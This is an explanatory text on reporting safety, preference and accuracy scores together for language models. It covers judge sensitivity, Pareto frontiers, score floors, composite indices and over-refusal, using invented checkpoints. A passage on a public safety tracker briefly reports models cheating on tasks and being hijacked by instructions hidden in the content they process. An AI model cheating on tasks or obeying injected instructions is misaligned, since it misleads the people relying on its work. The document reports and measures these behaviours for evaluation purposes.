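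The safety half of the claim also depends on the judge. In Zhang's experiment, rewording the judge's instructions moved one model's harmful score by 24 points, and the ±1.9-point margin for a test of 1,000 prompts doesn't include that variation. When Zhang randomly redrew the set of prompts 1,000 times, the wording determined whether GLM-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked safer in 84% of the draws. In a second experiment with several judges, GLM-5 as judge marked 14.2% of answers as harmful and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 7.9%. The choice of judge explains only part of that gap, because the two judges used different wordings and GLM-5's wordings had also produced higher scores when Claude used them.

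On classification tasks, the script that extracts the answers can have an even larger effect on measured accuracy. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final number from one model's replies to GSM8K, the model's measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. On a test of 1,000 items, the standard error for either figure would be below 2 percentage points and would not reveal the problem.

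## How to report safety, preference and accuracy together

A developer with several versions of a model usually has to choose one to release, and the way the scores are reported can determine which version looks best. Suppose the developer has three checkpoints (versions saved during training) with the invented scores below. Harmlessness is 100 minus the harmful score, so higher is better in every column.

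| Checkpoint | Harmlessness | Win rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95 | 45 | 70 |
| Q | 80 | 60 | 76 |
| R | 78 | 58 | 74 |

These nine numbers lead to different conclusions in different forms of report.

| Form of report | Result | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Table of separate scores | No overall winner | How much each score should count |
| Plot with its Pareto frontier | P and Q stay in, R drops out | Whether small leads are real |
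| Best accuracy above a floor on harmlessness | P if the floor is 90, Q if it is 75 | Differences in harmlessness above the floor |
| Composite score | Q with equal weights, P if harmlessness counts for half | The separate scores |

### Separate scores

A table of separate scores lets readers apply their own priorities. The maker of a homework app for children might choose P, and a company that sorts invoices would probably choose Q.

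Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists results separately for each benchmark. A news report on its launch, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, shows why this is useful. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often on ordinary tasks, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the hardest to hijack with instructions hidden in the content it was processing. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time. The second result matters most to someone whose agent reads strangers' emails, and a single safety ranking could easily hide it.

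The tracker has 17 benchmarks, so few people will read the whole table, and a developer can quote only the flattering columns. Developers can also leave columns out. Kaiyom and colleagues looked for existing published results on HELM Safety's five benchmarks for 24 prominent models. They found none for 13 of the models, and no model had up-to-date results on all five. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that almost all leading developers report scores on capability benchmarks, but testing for responsible AI is not keeping up with the technology.

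A single column can also hide differences, because it usually averages over several kinds of request. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, tested 20 models in ten areas of safety. The models' average scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%, and scores also varied by area. Q's 80 for harmlessness could mean 80 in each of ten areas, or 95 in eight of them and 20 in the other two, and most developers would release only the first model.

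### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Q dominates R because it is 2 points ahead on all three scores. Neither P nor Q dominates the other, since P is more harmless and Q has the better win rate and accuracy. The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other model dominates, here P and Q. Anyone who cares only about these three scores can ignore R, whatever their priorities.

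A plot of two scores also shows how much of one a developer gives up to gain some of the other. Scale AI gives these averages for its Fortress benchmark; they differ slightly from those on its leaderboard.

| Model | Risk score (lower is safer) | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8% |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78.05 | 0.06% |

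None of these four models dominates another, but some trade-offs between them are much better than others. Moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 adds about 8 points of risk and removes 17 points of over-refusal. Moving from o1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro adds 45 points of risk and removes only 4 points of over-refusal, so a developer would need an unusual reason to do it.

A frontier drawn without margins of error can exclude a model by chance. Suppose Q and R were each tested on separate samples of 1,000 harmful prompts, 805 everyday requests and 1,000 classification items. The margins of error on Q's three 2-point leads would be about ±3.6, ±4.8 and ±3.8 points, so each lead could be due to chance. Testing both models on the same items would usually narrow the margins, but the claim that Q dominates R would still depend on all three leads being real.

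Adding more scores makes it rarer for one model to dominate another, meaning to beat it on every test. If each test were an independent coin flip between two models, the chance that the first dominated the second would be 1 in 8 with three tests and about 1 in 131,000 with 17. Real scores tend to rise and fall together, so dominance is more common than that. Still, on a long list of benchmarks almost every model can be on the frontier, so being there means very little.

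### Comparing methods across their settings

Many training methods have a setting that shifts the balance between safety and helpfulness. A single run gives one point on the plot, and runs with different settings trace a curve, as in the BFPO experiments described earlier.

Suppose P and Q come from one method, with weights of 2 and 1 respectively on the safety reward, and R comes from a rival method that its designers ran once. Lowering the weight from 2 to 1 gives up some harmlessness for a higher win rate and accuracy, and the result, Q, beats R on every measure. Someone who compared only P and R would miss this and conclude that the rival method gives up harmlessness to gain 13 points of win rate and 4 of accuracy. The rival method should also be run at other settings, because one of them might produce a checkpoint that beats Q.

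*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model whose setting is a written policy. The reward model reads a conversation, the latest reply and a list of safety rules, and outputs a reward between 0 and 1. A developer can make the rules stricter without retraining the reward model. Training a language model under each of several policies, from lenient to strict, would give one point per policy.

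This works only if the reward responds properly to the wording of the rules. Jiang and colleagues had a language model list kinds of violation within a category such as violence, order them by severity, and write guidelines that banned only the worst one, the worst two, and so on. Some guidelines were looser or stricter than intended, so the researchers kept a pair of guidelines only if they could be 95% confident that the stricter one caught more than 95% of the replies that the looser one caught. That takes at least 59 replies, even if the stricter guideline catches all of them. When the researchers checked 100 of the remaining pairs by hand, 85 were in the intended order.

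They report that training with this reward model "consistently expands the Pareto frontier" between safety and usefulness, meaning that the resulting models were safer at the same level of usefulness, or more useful at the same level of safety. Testing a claim like this requires about as many runs for each rival method as for the new one, because a method with ten runs has more chances than a method with two to reach the frontier by luck.

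Hypervolume summarizes a frontier as a single number. It is the volume of the region that the models on the frontier dominate, measured from a reference point that the evaluator chooses. If the reference point is zero on all three scores, each model dominates a box whose side lengths are its scores.

P's box = 95 × 45 × 70 = 299,250

Q's box = 80 × 60 × 76 = 364,800

overlap = 80 × 45 × 70 = 252,000

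hypervolume = 299,250 + 364,800 − 252,000 = 412,050

The largest possible value is 100³, so P and Q together cover about 41% of it. R adds nothing because its box lies inside Q's.

The choice of reference point can affect hypervolume as much as the models do. If the evaluator moves the reference point to 50 on win rate, reasoning that a model should at least match its baseline, P's contribution drops to zero even though P is still on the frontier. A paper that reports hypervolume should therefore state the reference point. Hypervolume is useful for comparing two methods over a range of settings, but it doesn't help a developer choose between P and Q.

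### A floor on one score

Developers often think of safety as a requirement rather than something to trade off. A report can reflect this by setting a minimum score on one axis, then giving the best score on another among the models that meet it. If harmlessness must be at least 90, only P qualifies. If the minimum is 75, all three models qualify and Q has the highest accuracy.

Yuan and colleagues describe OpenAI's safe completions as a way to "maximize model helpfulness within safety constraints". Their reward is less strict than that, because it multiplies helpfulness by safety. A reply that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety gets a higher reward than a perfectly safe reply that scores 0.6 for helpfulness.

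A floor is easy to explain and suits legal or contractual requirements, but a small difference in score can change whether a model passes. Q, which scores 80, passes a floor of 80 and fails a floor of 81. On 1,000 prompts, that score has a margin of error of about ±2.5 points, so random variation could decide the outcome. Requiring the lower end of the interval, about 77.5, to clear the floor is safer. Q then meets a floor of 77 but not one of 78. A non-inferiority margin applies the same idea to a loss of accuracy.

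The method also gives no credit for anything above the floor. With a floor of 75, a new checkpoint that scored 99 for harmlessness, 60 for win rate and 75.9 for accuracy would lose to Q by a tenth of a point, which hardly anyone would want.

Developers should set the floor before they see the scores, because otherwise they can pick one that favours a preferred model. A report can also state in one sentence which model has the best accuracy over each range of floors, so that readers with a different requirement can find their own answer. Here Q has the best accuracy for any floor up to 80, and P has the best accuracy for floors above 80 and up to 95.

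### Composite scores

A composite score combines several scores by a formula, most often a weighted average. With equal weights, P gets 70, Q gets 72 and R gets 70. If harmlessness has a weight of 0.5 and win rate and accuracy have 0.25 each, P gets 76.25, Q gets 74 and R gets 72. When win rate and accuracy share the remaining weight equally, P overtakes Q once harmlessness has more than about 41% of the total. The winner therefore depends on the weights the evaluator chooses, and no measurement can show which weights are right.

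A weighted average respects dominance as long as every weight is positive, so R can't overtake Q. But it can miss good compromises. Suppose a fourth checkpoint, T, scores 86, 51 and 72. None of the others dominates it, and it has the best win rate and accuracy of any checkpoint with a harmlessness of at least 85. No set of weights makes T the winner, because a blend of 40% of P's scores and 60% of Q's gives 86, 54 and 73.6, which is at least as good as T on every score. Either P or Q therefore always has a higher weighted average than T.

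Published composites can hide large losses. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) compares ways of fine-tuning a model on data in which a tenth of the examples are harmful. Its average for the AGNEWS news-sorting task matches this formula:

composite = (accuracy + 100 − harmful score) / 2

A model with 90% accuracy and a harmful score of 10% gets the same combined score, 90, as a model with 98% accuracy and a harmful score of 18%, even though the second model gives harmful answers almost twice as often. Here are five of the paper's ten methods, with Llama 3.1 8B as the starting model.

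| Method | Accuracy | Harmful score | Composite | On the frontier of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.6% | 29.1% | 79.3 | Yes |
| SafeInstr (adds safety examples) | 87.2% | 25.6% | 80.8 | Yes |
| Random 80% of the data | 86.4% | 23.9% | 81.3 | Yes |
| DSIR (selects data by similarity to a target) | 75.7% | 9.0% | 83.3 | No |
| SOT (the paper's own method) | 85.9% | 5.4% | 90.3 | Yes |

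DSIR has a higher composite score than ordinary fine-tuning, although it misclassifies about twice as many articles (24.3% against 12.4%) and would be a poor news classifier. SOT beats DSIR on both harmfulness and accuracy, and the separate scores show its advantages more clearly than the composite does. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, SOT lowers the harmful score by 24 points but also lowers accuracy by 1.7 points, a loss that the composite doesn't show.

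The frontier isn't a perfect guide here either. It includes training on a random 80% of the data, which comes out ahead of several methods designed for safety, and the differences in accuracy among the top methods are small enough to be due to chance on 1,000 test items.

Rounding and letter grades remove even more detail. In the index on EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* page, Gemini 2.5 Flash (with component scores of 55, 95 and 68), DeepSeek V3.2 (55, 96 and 68) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (51, 96 and 71) all get an overall score of 73. DeepSeek V3.2 gets the same score as Gemini 2.5 Flash even though it is one point higher on the second component and equal on the other two. All three models get a B, which covers scores from 65 to 79.

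### The Safety Index and the choice of mean

A composite score can include over-refusal, so that a model can't score well by refusing everything. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 1 December 2026) introduced one such score, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index. It uses five evaluations, including adapted versions of Fortress and OR-Bench, and combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones in what the company calls a "refusal-weighted mean". The refusal rate counts for more because the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out bias, manipulation and other topics on which the right answer is a matter of judgment.

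If the mean is an ordinary weighted average and w is the weight on refusals, then

score = w × refusal rate + (1 − w) × compliance rate

where w is above 0.5. Its exact value can decide a ranking. In an invented example, model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 95%.

| Weight on refusals | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84.0 | 92.5 |
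| 0.6 | 86.8 | 92.0 |
| 0.8 | 92.4 | 91.0 |

A overtakes B at a weight of about 0.76. A heavy weight also partly defeats the purpose of including over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything would still score 80 with a weight of 0.8.

A harmonic mean avoids this, because one very low score pulls the whole result down. HiveTrace uses it to rank guardrails, the filters that screen requests and replies. For each dataset, it combines the share of safe content that the filter lets through, s, with the share of harmful content that it catches, h:

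score = 2 × s × h / (s + h)

A filter that blocks everything has an s of 0, so its harmonic mean is also 0. The harmonic mean also separates P from R, which tied at 70 with equal weights. P drops to 63.8 because of its low win rate, while R drops only to 68.8. But using the harmonic mean involves a hidden judgment that balance matters, which P's users may not share. The choice of mean hardly matters when the scores are closer together. The news sorter, with 98% accuracy and a harmful score of 18%, gets 89.3 instead of the arithmetic mean of 90.

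For the Safety Index, Artificial Analysis also tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally without safety filters. These setups reflect what a determined attacker could do with each kind of model. They do not show which model would be safer if both had the same filter, so a company that plans to add its own filter to an open model should not use the index for that comparison.

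Some composite scores have weights that nobody chose on purpose, because the number of prompts of each kind acts as the weight. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* dataset has 150 harmless and 150 toxic prompts for each model and gives a 1 for each desired response. A model that refuses everything averages 50% over all 300 prompts. With another 1,200 harmless prompts, the same model would get 10%.

### Scores that depend on the other models

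Stanford's HELM project, which produced HELM Safety, has ranked models on some of its leaderboards by mean win rate. A model's win rate on a test is the share of the other models that it outscores, and its mean win rate is the average of these shares over the tests. Despite the name, this measure does not involve a judge's preferences.

P outscores both other checkpoints on harmlessness but neither on win rate or accuracy, so its mean is 33%. R outscores neither on harmlessness and only P on the other two measures, which also gives 33%, though the tie depends on which checkpoints are compared.

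| Checkpoints compared | P | R |
|---|---|---|
| P and R | 33% | 67% |
| P, Q and R | 33% | 33% |
| P, Q, R and a new one with 85, 61 and 77 | 33% | 22% |

R goes from first to last against P, though neither checkpoint has changed. Mean win rate is attractive because it counts only the order of the models, so the tests don't need to share a scale. For the same reason, it treats a lead of 0.1 points like a lead of 30. HELM Safety began with 24 models, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page uses data on 81 from a later version, so mean win rates calculated on the two sets could not be compared.

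A model's safety grade can also depend on other models. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades systems from Poor to Excellent, overall and for each kind of hazard, by the share of replies that break its rules. The grades are generally relative to a reference made from the two safest small open-weight models on the benchmark. If MLCommons updated the reference after small models became safer, a product with an unchanged violation rate could get a lower grade. Relative grading is reasonable for a buyer who wants to know which products are competitive, but it makes the grade a poor record of progress over time.

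### A minimal report

A usable report on a single model fits in one table. The invented figures below compare P with the model it was trained from. Both versions answered the same items. The win rate is measured against the earlier version, so that version scores 50%.

| Measure | Before | P | Change, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (1,000 harmful prompts) | 70% | 95% | +25 ± 3 |
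| Harmlessness in the weakest area, privacy (100 of those prompts) | 52% | 81% | +29 ± 12 |
| Harmless prompts refused (500) | 4% | 21% | +17 ± 4 |
| Win rate (805 requests, ties count as half) | 50% | 45% | −5 ± 3 |
| Accuracy (1,000 items, unanswered items count as wrong) | 75% | 70% | −5 ± 2 |
| Coverage (the same 1,000 items) | 99% | 92% | −7 ± 2 |

The last row lets a reader divide accuracy by coverage and find that P is right on 76.1% of the items it answers, compared with 75.8% before. Without that row, P would appear to have become worse at the task, but the loss comes mainly from unanswered items, which the rise in over-refusal may explain. The developer should probably work on refusals before trying to teach the model anything. It is still worth checking whether the unanswered items are unusually hard, because skipping them would inflate the 76.1%.

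The notes under the table should include the judge's name and full instructions, the generation settings, and how the script found the labels. They should also include how items were handled when a filter blocked them or a fallback model answered them, because this changed Claude Fable 5's score on one science test by almost 38 points. Counting blocked prompts in a separate row instead of in the safety score separates the model's behaviour from the filter's, as long as readers can see how many prompts are missing. Truthfulness needs its own row if the developer makes claims about it, because it is almost unrelated to how strictly a model refuses.

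A composite score can go in an extra row, with its formula and weights. Artificial Analysis, for example, lists a weight beside each of the six evaluations of decision tasks that its Decision Index combines. Readers who disagree with the weights can then calculate their own score from the separate rows.

When results are published for each item, other researchers can count how many answers flipped, look at a single area of safety or apply a different rule for refusals. The Stanford AIMS Lab version of OR-Bench detects refusals crudely, by searching for typical phrases, but it also keeps each model's original replies, so others can grade them again with a better judge.
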